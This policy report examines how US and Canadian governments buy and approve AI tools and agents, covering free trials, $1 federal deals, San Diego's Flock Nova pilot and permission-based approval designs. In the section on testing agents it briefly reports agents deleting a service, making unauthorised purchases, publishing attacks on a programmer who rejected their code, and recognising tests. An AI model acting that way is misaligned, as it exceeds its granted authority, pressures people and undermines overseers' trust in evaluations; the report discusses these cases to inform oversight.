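In a full purchase, a city can ask about a product when it writes the solicitation, scores the proposals and negotiates the contract. Free trials and small purchases leave out some or all of these steps.

| Route | How the AI arrives | What the city often skips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing card | An employee buys a subscription that costs less than the city's limit | Competition, negotiation and, in some cities, any notice to the IT department |
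| Free account | An employee signs up online | The same steps, and there is no payment for anyone to notice later |
| Free or very cheap pilot | A supplier offers a trial | Competition, and sometimes negotiation |
| Cooperative purchasing | The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated | Its own solicitation, and usually the chance to add terms about AI |
| New feature | A supplier adds AI to software the city already uses | Any new decision to buy |

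Three of the seven cities had begun to change their purchasing rules for AI. Cities were adding questions about training data and testing to their solicitations, and adding clauses to their contracts that let them monitor a product's performance. But an employee who pays by card or opens a free account normally accepts the supplier's standard terms, so the city never asks the new questions or adds the new clauses.

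An IT director whom the researchers call Adrian said his department had little control over purchases below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, and often learned of them only afterwards. He also recalled an employee who had used a free AI transcription tool without proper consent for the data it collected. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business, and the supplier could have used the recordings to improve its models. Such accounts show that some staff use unapproved tools, but the study has no figures on how many.

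Cooperative purchasing, also called piggybacking, is a sensible way to buy standard goods, because a small city gets a price that a larger government negotiated and saves months of work. It suits AI less well because the first government wrote the contract for its own purposes. Suppose a county buys a chatbot to tell people when its offices are open, and a city then uses the same contract to get a chatbot for tenants who face eviction. The county had little reason to demand high accuracy on housing law, and the city will probably not reopen the terms.

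A city can't easily refuse AI that arrives as a new feature in software it already depends on. Six of the 19 interviewees described struggling to switch off AI features in products their cities needed. Some suppliers would not let cities opt out of new features or of having their data used for training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker, but payroll software is harder to give up.

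Some cities have closed part of the gap. One sends anything that involves a company, including donations, through a central purchasing review. Three have set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. The strength of a review depends on the reviewer's authority. In one city with a mandatory review, an IT leader turned down a product because the supplier called basic information about its performance "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and those cities often bought products that failed to meet their standards.

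### Why cities use price to judge risk

A purchasing threshold is the price below which staff may buy with little or no central review. A procurement director in the study said cities set thresholds to "triage risk", treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This works well for most goods. If an employee chooses a bad $200 chair, the city loses about $200, and holding a competition would cost more than that in staff time.

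The harm an AI tool could cause has little to do with its price. The transcription tool was free, but it could have exposed confidential conversations. A $20-a-month tool that summarises complaints could leave out the fact that makes a resident's complaint urgent.

Suppliers can also lower the price without changing the product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company now gives US governments free licences that normally cost $15 per user per month, and bills usage separately at half price. At the normal rate, licences for 10,000 employees would cost $1.8 million a year, enough to require a full review almost anywhere. Under the promotion the licences cost nothing, although the same staff would be using the same software with the same data.

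Small purchases can also add up. If 300 employees each buy a $20 monthly subscription, the city spends $72,000 a year on a product that nobody chose for the city as a whole, even though each employee may have followed the rules.

Thresholds are still useful because a city that reviewed every subscription in depth would soon have a backlog. San Diego had this problem with its surveillance ordinance. In late 2023, KPBS reported, the city listed more than 300 technologies that fit the law's original definition, including Google Maps and email newsletter software. The council had approved only a handful by then.

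### Flock Nova in San Diego

In December 2025 the San Diego police signed a contract for a one-year pilot of Flock Nova, a platform that lets officers search many kinds of police data in one place. The pilot was free, but the price would rise to $230,000 a year afterward, according to a copy of the contract that Axios obtained through a public records request and reported on in *Scoop*.

Nova combines data from licence-plate readers, video, emergency calls, police records and evidence files. The contract also gave the police access to data from other law enforcement agencies and to "open source intelligence", meaning information gathered from public sources.

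Flock was already controversial in the city. On 9 December, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted 5–3 to keep using all 54 of its approved surveillance technologies, as Tamrat reported in the *Voice & Viewpoint*. That month two council members also asked the police to consider other suppliers for the city's surveillance network. The Privacy Advisory Board didn't know about the Nova contract until Axios showed it to the board.

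Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew, who oversees this work for the police, said that Nova didn't need approval because it analyses data from surveillance technology that the city had already approved. He said that the police wanted to spare officers from logging in to several systems, and that Nova would not have used data from the plate readers. The police never activated Nova and no longer planned to, because they were short of resources. McAndrew added that the police would not have had to tell the public if they had started using it.

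San Diego's ordinance requires a vote on new surveillance technology even when the city pays nothing for it, so the free year did not exempt Nova. The police relied instead on an exclusion for software they use to analyse approved or exempt technology and its data. Council member Raul Campillo had added that exclusion during the January 2024 meeting at which the council amended the ordinance. Council president Sean Elo-Rivera objected, saying he was very concerned about "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved", according to KPBS.

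The police's reading of the exclusion is plausible for most of Nova. The ordinance also exempts emergency dispatch and records systems, so software that analyses their data would be exempt too. The case for exempting the "open source intelligence" is weaker, because the ordinance exempts open-source databases that the general public widely uses, and a collection that a surveillance company assembles for police may not qualify.

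Nobody outside the department had to settle this question. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," the board's chair, Tim Blood, told Axios. Homayra Yusufi, a leader of a coalition that campaigns for surveillance oversight, called the exemption a "technical loophole" and said Nova would extend the power of the city's existing plate readers. If she is right, the contract arguably needed a public review, because the ordinance requires one when a contract would expand what an approved technology can do. McAndrew's statement that Nova would not have used plate data weakens that argument, but the platform can combine such data with other records, so the need for a review might have depended on how the police set it up.

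The exemption also took Nova out of the ordinance's later checks. The city must publish its contracts for surveillance technology as far as the law allows, but this rule doesn't cover exempt software, which is also left out of the annual reports. Those reports lead to a yearly review in which the council can renegotiate, change or cancel its approval, as KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) explains. After the council voted in November 2026 to end its use of Flock's plate readers, nearly all officers lost access by noon the next day, according to a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by PANA. If the police had put Nova into use, it would not have come up for this review.

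There is no evidence that Nova harmed anyone, and the police may have been right about the law. But the case shows that when departments apply the ordinance's definition themselves, others may learn little.

### AI for a dollar

Vendors have offered the federal government much larger promotions. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. OpenAI said that by September 2026 more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT through existing agreements, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026).

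An authorised employee at a federal agency can usually buy with a government card without seeking competing quotes if the purchase is below the micro-purchase limit and the price is reasonable. The standard limit rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. A $1 offer for a whole agency is far below either figure.

Free services raise a different legal problem because the Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from accepting voluntary services. The ban is partly meant to stop suppliers from doing the work first and then pressing Congress to pay for it. GAO has long interpreted the law as allowing free services if the supplier agrees in writing, in advance, not to ask for payment. Charging a dollar makes the deal a purchase, which may be one reason the companies did not give their products away.

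The low price didn't exempt agencies from the main federal rules on AI. They still needed the chief information officer's approval and a security authorisation. A $1 chatbot used to help decide loan applications would need the same testing and impact assessment as a million-dollar product.

GSA added some central oversight when it replaced OpenAI's first offer. Agencies can order through the Multiple Award Schedule, and GSA's terms for AI apply. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a summary of GSA's documents, OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and both will assess progress after a year.

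The OneGov offers were therefore a fast and public way to buy AI, not evasion, but they did weaken one ordinary check. An agency must explain why it needs $1.8 million of licences and what it will give up to pay for them, but if the licences cost $1, it can take them first and look for uses later.

The new OpenAI offer also covers state, local and tribal governments. A city that accepts it would rely on an agreement GSA negotiated, much as in cooperative purchasing. The free licences would fall below any city's threshold, though usage charges might not.

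### What happens when the cheap period ends?

The federal promotions have begun to turn into ordinary spending. OpenAI's $1 offer ended in September 2026. Until the end of 2028, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use. Anthropic replaced its offer with a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its price of $0.47 per agency, but only to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

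Wilkinson writes that agencies have been dealing with "dependency on promotional pricing". The new prices are also hard to budget for. The analyst firm Gartner warned that usage-based costs are hard to predict because suppliers reveal too little about how they calculate them. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An official who approved a $1 product in 2025 would have had little idea what it would cost in 2027.

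GSA says OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools. If GSA measured these savings against normal prices, the figure overstates the benefit, because many agencies would have bought fewer licences, or none, at full price.

These deals show that promotions lead to paid offers, but not how many agencies accept them. There is no good figure for cities either. The San Diego police dropped Nova without paying anything, so trials don't always lead to purchases. Suppliers evidently still think trials are worthwhile. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports that (US)AI, a Maryland company, agreed in October 2026 to offer governments discounted pilots until September 2028.

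### The case for trials

A trial can give a city information that a supplier's proposal can't. Suppliers in the seven-city study tested their products on their own data, so cities couldn't compare results across products. Staff also had trouble interpreting the figures. A privacy specialist said that her department asked suppliers for a standard measure of accuracy but didn't know what counted as a good result. If her department tried a product on 200 of its own letters, it could count how many replies an employee had to correct.

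A trial before the main contract would also help cities that otherwise have to sign before they can use a product, because staff could find some of its problems while the city could still decide not to buy it. Trials can be very cheap, and Johnson and colleagues mention a generative AI pilot that cost one city $5. Some cities worked with academics, for example to evaluate a pilot of an AI productivity tool.

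Free trials and small purchases are also faster. *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies* (Bennet, 2026) reports that federal officials at an August 2026 forum said conventional purchasing was struggling to keep up with AI. If a purchase takes a year, the agency may end up with a product that its supplier has already replaced. A short trial lets staff test the version they would use.

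A free trial is useful evidence only if someone decides beforehand what to measure. The San Diego police wanted Nova to save officers time, so a proper trial would have recorded how long searches took with and without it. Without such measurements, staff may get used to a product, and their habit may become the main argument for paying for it.

Trials can also affect real people, which is why Canada treats a pilot as a live system once it contributes to decisions about clients. An agency can avoid much of this risk by starting with closed cases or synthetic data, as Canada's pay department did with its AI assistant, and seeking approval before it moves to live cases. San Francisco's one-year police pilots, by contrast, can involve the public from the start. Tests on closed cases can show whether the product is accurate enough to be worth a live trial, but they can't show whether employees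 will check its work less carefully once they rely on it every day.

The agency should also settle the later price before the trial begins, while it can still easily choose another supplier. Nova's contract did this, so the police knew from the start that a second year would cost $230,000. The council could have weighed that figure too if anyone had told it about the contract.

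## What does an approval cover when the purchase is an AI agent?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, released a tool for making AI agents. Agent Designer uses Google's Gemini and runs on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. All 3 million personnel can use it without knowing how to code, according to the department's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the tool builds the agent.

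The agents can use several data sources, including sensitive but unclassified images. Staff use them to draft reports on lessons learned, describe images and analyse financial data. A person should review each draft before submitting it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, and had used them about 1.1 million times.

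That is an average of about 11 uses per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of uses, so many others have probably had very few. The department also calls them "custom AI assistants", and some may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions. The total is therefore better evidence of how easily staff can create agents than of how many agents do consequential work.

The department approved the platform, which has a security authorisation for unclassified work. An official told Breaking Defense that the platform met "rigorous security controls" and that the authorisation rested on clear operational boundaries. Those controls protect sensitive data, but they don't determine whether a particular agent should be used to rank people for promotion, for example. Staff can share a new agent with their team "for immediate deployment", and the announcement mentions no separate review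 of each agent. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later counted hundreds of thousands of agents in the platform's first six months.

Agents at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work closer to decisions about the public. In December 2025 the FDA made agentic tools available to all its employees. The agents help with tasks including reviews of products before they go on sale, inspections and managing meetings, according to Mendez (2025) in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*. The models don't train on what staff enter or on data from regulated companies. An FDA spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents don't make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

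The FDA also held a two-month contest in which employees could build agents for problems they chose and present them in January 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rolls Out Agentic Models in Bid to ‘Modernize’ Regulatory Workflows*. The agency had therefore accepted agents in general before anyone knew what its employees would build.

Other agencies are giving agents more independence. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, had nearly 200 agentic bots running autonomously by September 2026, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents.

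### How agents outgrow an approval

An agent platform has no single use for a reviewer to approve. San Diego faced this problem when police began using the cameras on its traffic streetlights, and Axios traces the city's surveillance ordinance to the dispute over that use. But those cameras can only watch a street, while an agent platform can summarise strategy documents for one office and check expenses for another, and an employee can add a third use by typing a request. Natalie Buda Smith, who directs digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment", as Will reports. This describes well how agencies now consume AI, but most approval rules still treat it as a piece of equipment.

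An office can also widen an agent's permissions without buying anything. Ordinary databases already have this weakness, as in the alleged out-of-state searches of San Francisco's license plate data. But a wrong database setting exposes information that a person must then act on, while an agent with too much access can act immediately, thousands of times.

Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read case files and send email could send a file to the wrong person. Breaking Defense describes a case in which an Amazon agent named Kiro reportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a software service was to delete it and start again. Kiro could do this without asking anyone, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Whoever gave Kiro its access presumably intended it for ordinary maintenance.

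The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board tells departments to report product updates such as a camera's sharper zoom or a program's new connection to a larger system, even when the supplier made them on its own initiative. A new language model is harder to describe than a sharper zoom, because it may write clearer letters but also apply an ambiguous eligibility rule differently, a change the supplier may not have intended or noticed.

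The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models, partly for this reason. Bill Watkins, its director of federal IT management, said this lets the agency "trust exactly what these models are going to produce". He said the agency also monitors them continuously. "Exactly" is too strong, since a language model can answer the same question in different ways, but keeping the same model removes one source of change.

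Employees were building automation on approved platforms before language models arrived. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team at the Defense Logistics Agency that builds software bots to handle repetitive processes. The bots run continuously, but one trained team chooses the processes and builds the bots, so a manager can ask that team what exists. Agent Designer removes the need for training, which had informally limited how many tools staff created. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was already building shared systems for applying its policies to AI, because doing it later would be "like herding cats".

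Finally, an agent can call on services that the reviewer never saw. Programs have long exchanged data through application programming interfaces, and San Diego's ordinance names these interfaces in its definition of surveillance technology. A programmer normally chooses each connection in conventional software in advance, but an agent may choose among its connections while it works. Even a reviewer who knows the full list can't tell which ones the agent will use for a given task, or in what order. For example, an agent running a vending machine for the *Wall Street Journal* bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", which someone approving a system to restock snacks would not have expected.

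The General Services Administration's new contract clause deals with part of this problem. Suppliers must pass its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, and must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But if an agency connects the agent to a payment service it buys under another contract, the payment company would probably have no duties under the agent's contract, because it isn't the agent supplier's subcontractor.

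### A hypothetical benefits office

Suppose an office that pays housing support to 20,000 people buys an agent that can read case files, write to claimants and suspend payments. At first the office switches on only the reading and writing, so the agent summarises each file for an officer and asks claimants for missing documents. Six months later the office is short of staff, and a manager lets the agent suspend payments when it finds that a claimant no longer qualifies.

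Just by changing a setting, the manager could let the agent do more serious harm than it could before. Staff can correct a mistaken letter by sending another, but a claimant who misses a payment may be unable to pay the rent. If the agent checked all 20,000 files overnight and wrongly suspended payments on 1% of them, 200 people would lose money before staff arrived at work.

No real office would face all three sets of rules, so the table treats the hypothetical office in turn as a San Diego city office, a Canadian federal department and a US federal agency.

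| | San Diego | Canada | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review at the start? | Probably nothing, because of the ordinance's exemptions | Using the agent on real files to help officers decide | The purchase, and any high-impact use |
| Who decides? | The department decides whether the ordinance applies; if it does, the council votes | The department, or the Treasury Board at the highest risk level | Officials in the agency |
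| What happens when the office adds payment authority? | Nothing if the agent is exempt; otherwise a new council vote | The department must update its assessment | The agency must apply the high-impact safeguards, but needn't approve the purchase again |

The office could reasonably claim any of three exemptions from San Diego's ordinance, which the City Council made for case management systems, "operational business applications" and software for handling residents' requests and complaints. Without an exemption, the ordinance would appear to cover the agent, because its definition includes software used to analyse or process electronic information about individuals.

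None of the exemptions fits perfectly. An agent that reads a case management system isn't necessarily one itself. The exemption for correspondence covers communications "initiated by" individuals, but this agent also writes to people who haven't contacted the city. A lawyer could argue either side. But the office decides first whether an exemption applies, and an office that wants the agent has little reason to choose the interpretation that leads to months of hearings.

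If the agent is exempt, it stays exempt when it gains the new payment authority, because the exemptions depend mainly on what kind of software it is and not on how much harm it can do. If it isn't exempt, staff need the council's approval to use it for a purpose, or in a manner, that the approved use policy doesn't describe. Unless the original policy mentioned suspending payments, the manager would have to write to the Privacy Advisory Board, wait up to 90 days and then go to the council, even though the city was buying nothing. The board's guide is less definite. It tells departments that the council "may need to approve" a change in an approved technology's risks.

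Canada's directive would apply from the first day the agent worked on real files, because the Government of Canada counts a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility as partial automation. The department would have to complete the directive's questionnaire and carry out the duties for the resulting level.

Giving the agent authority over payments would clearly require a new assessment, because the agent would begin to make the decision itself. The directive's 2023 text would require a human to make that decision at the upper two levels, so the manager could let the agent suspend payments alone at level II but not above it. The new authority might not raise the rating enough to reach the upper two levels, since one serious harm adds only a few points to the score.

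A more limited agent, one that only checked that forms were complete and forwarded them, could start outside the directive because Canada would treat its work as clerical. If the department later added payment authority, it would have no earlier assessment to update, and somebody would have to notice that the directive had begun to apply.

Before a US federal agency signed a contract for an AI agent, its chief information officer would have to approve the purchase and its staff would have to list the likely risks. Whether the safeguards for high-impact AI also applied would depend on what the agent did. GovCIO Media's *Beyond Automation* describes OMB's April 2025 memoranda as covering agentic systems, but the memoranda contain no special category for an agent's permissions.

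While the agent only summarised files, the agency could argue that its output wasn't a principal basis for any decision, because an officer read the file too. The Office of Personnel Management used similar reasoning about hiring tools in August, as Alder reported. The argument would fail once the agent could suspend a payment itself, because its output would then be the only basis for the decision. The agency would then have to test the agent for this use, complete an impact assessment and have an official accept the risk.

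The agency wouldn't have to repeat the purchase review, because the contract would be the same. GSA's clause wouldn't cover the change either, because it requires notice of changes by the supplier, and the agency made this one. The safeguards would therefore depend on whether the manager who changed the setting told the officials who oversee high-impact AI, which the manager might not do if the change seemed like routine administration.

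All three sets of rules rely on the office or department that uses the agent to recognise the change as significant. Canada makes that easiest by giving examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment. San Diego gives the decision to the most independent body of the three, but this case probably wouldn't reach it.

### What can a test before purchase show?

The office should ask to test the agent before buying it. A test on old case files could show how often the agent misreads a document or misses a change of address, and whether it writes letters that are rude, confusing or in the wrong language. Breaking Defense quotes Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the Pentagon's AI office, as saying that the AI office's test team evaluates whole workflows that include AI. That is more useful than testing a model alone, because much of an agent's risk comes from the systems around it.

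But an agent that makes no errors in a test can still make many in use. Suppose the agent reviews 300 old files, chosen at random, and makes no wrong suspensions. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the office can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. With 20,000 claimants, that still allows up to 200 wrong suspensions each time the agent goes through the files. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 20 people, the office would need about 3,000 files without an error.

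This calculation also assumes that the live files will resemble the test files, but a change in the rent rules, a new application form or a rise in unemployment could bring cases that were rare or absent in the old records. The agent might handle these cases badly even if neither the software nor its permissions had changed.

New tools make the earlier results even less informative. Suppose an agent has five tools, such as a file search and an email account, and a task takes four steps, each using one tool. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible sequences. A sixth tool raises the number to 1,296. More than half of these include the new tool, so the original tests can't have covered them. Most would be pointless or harmless, but the testers would have to work out which ones matter, and a real task may take far more than four steps.

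Testers may also look for the wrong kind of failure. In another case that Breaking Defense describes, a programmer who maintained a public software project rejected a change proposed by an agent. The agent then wrote and published essays accusing the programmer of "prejudice" against AI, apparently without being told to. A buyer testing a coding agent would check whether its code worked, but few would have thought to check how it reacted to a refusal.

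Recent models also often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a trial may not carry over to ordinary work.

Some officials conclude that agencies shouldn't wait for better evidence. Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, told a conference in February 2026, "Don't wait for perfect," according to the agency. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said the military was in a race and couldn't take five to ten years to bring in something new.

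They have a point, because no amount of testing will make an agent perfect and an agency learns a lot from real use. But how much harm the agent's mistakes do in the meantime depends on what it is allowed to do. An employee can throw away a bad draft of a report, but mistakes in the benefits office would hurt claimants.

### Is a new permission a new use?

A defender of the existing rules could argue that they need no special provisions for agents, because all three already require some review of new uses. If agencies treated each new permission as a new use, the manager who let the agent suspend payments would trigger a review under the current wording.

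The legal texts support much of this argument. San Diego's phrase "in a manner" is broad enough to include suspending payments automatically. Canada's rule on changes to a system's "scope or functionality" is broader still. The US definition of a significant modification includes a major change in purpose or context. An agent's move from summarising files to stopping payments is surely such a change.

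The argument works less well for permissions that look minor. Suppose the benefits office lets its agent read claimants' bank records to make its summaries more complete. Canada would require a new assessment only if the department thought the change could affect decisions, and the US only if the agency considered the change "major". San Diego's council would have to vote only if the use policy had listed the agent's data sources precisely. A policy that allowed the agent to "use relevant records to administer housing support" might already cover reading the bank records, and perhaps suspending payments too.

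A broad reading of "new use" also cannot extend the approval requirement to a product the law excludes. San Diego's council would have no say over an exempt agent unless the ordinance were amended, even if the office recorded every change to the agent's permissions.

Model updates are another gap, because they can change an agent's behaviour without adding any permission or use. Canada's exemption for minor retraining could allow such a change without a reassessment.

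The greatest difficulty is volume. Pentagon staff built the department's first 103,000 agents in under five weeks. If each agent counted as a new use and took one hour to review, the reviews would occupy about 50 employees for a full year. The department was also losing people at the time. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a Pentagon official named Glassman spoke of a "workforce constraint" and presented AI partly as a response to it.

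The broad definition in San Diego's ordinance produced more reviews than the city could complete. Mayor Todd Gloria argued that the ordinance was overly broad and hampered the city's work, according to KPBS (2024). The council then added exemptions that cover much of the software a benefits agent would resemble.

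## How could approval be redesigned for AI agents, and at what cost?

An approval for an AI agent could state what the agent may do and for what purpose instead of naming a product. The benefits office in the earlier example would then get approval for an agent that reads case files and writes to claimants. The manager would need a new approval before letting the agent suspend payments, even though the software and the contract stayed the same.

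This suits the way governments increasingly buy AI. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, advises governments to use enterprise licences as a foundation. One licence can then support dozens of tools, and approving the licence settles little about any of them.

Some of the necessary paperwork already exists in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form that asks suppliers to list each function separately and describe every configuration option and default setting. A reviewer could see from it that the benefits agent can suspend payments, even if the office plans to leave that function off. San José, California, founded the coalition in November 2023 to write shared AI policies for public agencies, and more than 850 agencies had joined by August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

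The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Manual*, a template for agencies to adapt, has departments rate a system's autonomy on a four-step scale, from software that only makes recommendations to software that runs with no human intervention. Departments must also name who has the authority to stop the system. But one rating for the whole system is too coarse for an agent, which might send reminders by itself but only recommend suspensions. A list of permissions would show which actions the agent can take by itself and which it can only recommend.

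### San José's tiers

San José adjusts its privacy review to the risk of each proposed use. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office, which studied the process as an alternative to San Francisco's, San José's Digital Privacy Office bases its risk rating on three factors: whether the effect on people is helpful or punitive, how sensitive or identifying the data is, and whether people receive notice and can consent.

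The office can approve a low-risk use without a use plan, the city's equivalent of a use policy. For a medium-risk use, the department drafts a plan with the office, and the city posts it online for comment. A high-risk use also requires in-person meetings with residents and a published privacy review, which goes to the City Manager's Office and then the City Council. Departments report every year on the measures in their plans.

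San José also keeps a list of past decisions, the *Digital Privacy Precedent*, which includes technologies that the privacy officer rejected outright, approved after a brief review or approved after a longer one. A department can use the list to predict the decision before spending months on a proposal, and reviewers don't have to work out the same problem twice.

None of San José's three factors directly measures what software can do on its own. The GovAI manual comes closer, because it bases risk on whether people can opt out and how severe the harm could be, and severity depends partly on human oversight and whether the effects can be reversed. The manual lists automated spending and automated distribution of social benefits as signs of high risk. The benefits agent would therefore probably start in the middle tier while officers made the decisions and move to the top tier when it could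 stop payments.

In San José, the manager might not be allowed to make that change, because the city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) bans fully automated decisions without meaningful human oversight when they substantially affect people's rights or safety.

The manual's low-risk examples suit agents less well. They include tools for "sending electronic communications", which makes sense for an ordinary email program but not for an agent that chooses the recipient and the attachment. The manual advises reviewers to choose the higher tier when the risk is unclear, but this helps only if the reviewer notices that it is unclear.

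California's state government has a quicker route for routine office work with generative AI, which uses a separate form, the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025). The form excludes any use that needs confidential or personal data, or that rates as moderate or high risk. Those riskier uses require the second part of the state's main form, the department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The department can audit "low" ratings, which is a useful defence against optimistic answers. But the completed forms are confidential, so residents can't challenge a rating as they can in Canada.

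San José's process is a sensible model for agents, but there is little evidence of how well it works. The San Francisco auditors relied on San José's handbook and an interview with its staff, and didn't test whether San José puts uses in the right tier.

### Changes, expiry dates and free tools

The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) allows an agency to start a new review when a supplier changes a product's functions or releases a new version. The State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* requires the state to re-evaluate a generative AI contract that its technology department has already reviewed if the contract needs an amendment. Neither rule would have led to a review when the manager in the benefits office changed a setting, because the change involved neither the supplier nor a contract amendment.

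The agency's own changes therefore have to trigger review too. The strictest way to enforce this is to have the software block any new permission until someone outside the office enters an approval number. A supplier that updates its model every month could keep reviewers constantly busy, so for each new version the agency could automatically rerun a fixed set of closed cases and call in a reviewer only if the results differed by more than an agreed amount.

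An agent's permissions could expire on a set date unless the department asked to renew them and justified keeping the agent. San José already requires staff to stop using a system that no longer benefits the city, unless the chief information officer grants an exception. But that rule depends on somebody concluding that the system has failed, and the people who use it every day may be reluctant to do so. A missed renewal form could interrupt an important service, so an expired agent might keep its permission to read files but lose its permission to act.

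Free tools need a rule that doesn't depend on a purchase. San José's AI policy covers all systems the city deploys and applies to staff, contractors and volunteers who purchase, configure, develop or use AI, so it covers an employee who uses a free agent for city work. The city also tells staff to record their use of generative AI, and its *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) clarify that each person has to report each type of use only once. These reports take little effort and could reveal, for instance, that 40 employees summarise complaints with the same unapproved tool. But they depend on employees' honesty, and a city that blocks unapproved tools on its network can't easily block them on an employee's phone.

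### What the contract must secure

The reviewers can't enforce these conditions if the supplier controls the model and the logs. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes a standard supplier agreement with ten provisions, including performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The supplier must also keep its FactSheet up to date. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) reports that the supplier must explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias. Doty works for San José, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

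The FactSheet also asks how often the supplier updates its models and whether customers can stay on the current one. A supplier could truthfully answer that they can't, which would leave the buyer informed but unprotected. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a set of suggested contract terms for criminal justice agencies, goes further by calling for notice of any system change, new validation after updates, and a right to refuse updates that change the system's risks. Its terms would also let the agency end the contract because of concerns about rights.

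The right to refuse an update is especially valuable when the government buys an AI agent, because without it the supplier can replace the model that reviewers tested. Some suppliers run one version for all customers and can't offer that right cheaply. Running the old and new models side by side for a period, as in the General Services Administration's clause, is a reasonable substitute.

Other contract terms would help less. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) let the state audit the quality of a supplier's training data. An audit could expose some sources of bias, but a log of the agent's actions would be much more useful for finding out why it wrote to the wrong claimant. A contract for an agent should give the agency a usable copy of that log, and the right to suspend one permission without paying a penalty or losing the whole product.

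A few shared contracts could spread such terms widely. In one dataset, more than four in five state AI contracts went through a single cooperative purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If its standard contract included a right to logs, many states would get that right without negotiating; otherwise, many would probably lack it.

### A sample approval

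An approval for the benefits office's agent might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise housing support files and collect missing documents |
| Allowed data | Current claimants' case files; no bank records or web searches |
| Allowed actions | Read files, draft summaries, send reminders from approved templates, recommend suspensions |
| Forbidden actions | Suspend or change payments, close cases, create other agents, alter its own permissions or logs |
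| Volume limit | 200 letters a day |
| Spending limit | No purchases or payments; up to $2,000 a month in usage charges |
| Human sign-offs | An officer reads the full file before suspending a payment, and signs any letter that doesn't follow a template; each officer may approve at most 20 suspensions a day |
| Change triggers | A new model, tool, data source or action; a higher limit; a different group of claimants; the loss of a quarter of the reviewing officers |
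| Records | A log of every action, which the agency keeps for three years |
| Power to stop | Any officer can pause the agent; after a serious error, only the outside reviewer can restart it |
| Expiry | After 12 months, the agent can read files but not send letters |

The volume limit means a faulty template would reach 200 people on the first day instead of all 20,000. The limit of 20 suspensions gives an officer 24 minutes for each one in an eight-hour day, which should discourage automatic agreement. The trigger for lost staff covers a change unrelated to software that could make the sign-offs meaningless.

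Software can enforce the limits on data, actions, volume and spending, but it can't tell whether an officer has really read the file, or stop the agent from writing a persuasive but wrong recommendation. So the outside reviewer would still have to check some decisions against the original files.

### Could the reviewers keep up?

With one full-time administrator, San Francisco approved 53 surveillance policies between July 2021 and August 2024, or about 1.4 a month. The rate is about 0.9 a month if counted from July 2019, when the ordinance took effect.

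Even at 1.4 approvals a month, a city would need almost six years to approve 100 agents and 58 years to approve 1,000. A city with 10,000 employees would have 1,000 agents if one employee in ten built one. That share is plausible, because Pentagon staff built their agents quickly and San José helped create a course in which staff with no AI experience build their own assistants.

The comparison is rough, because San Francisco's policies also waited for lawyers, hearings and votes. But at 17.2 policies in a 2,000-hour working year, the administrator spent at most about 116 hours on each. The table shows one way a single reviewer could handle 1,000 agents in a year.

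| Tier | Agents | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | Registration under a class approval; the reviewer checks one in 20 for an hour | 45 |
| Medium | 90 | Eight hours each | 720 |
| High | 10 | 116 hours each, with a council vote | 1,160 |
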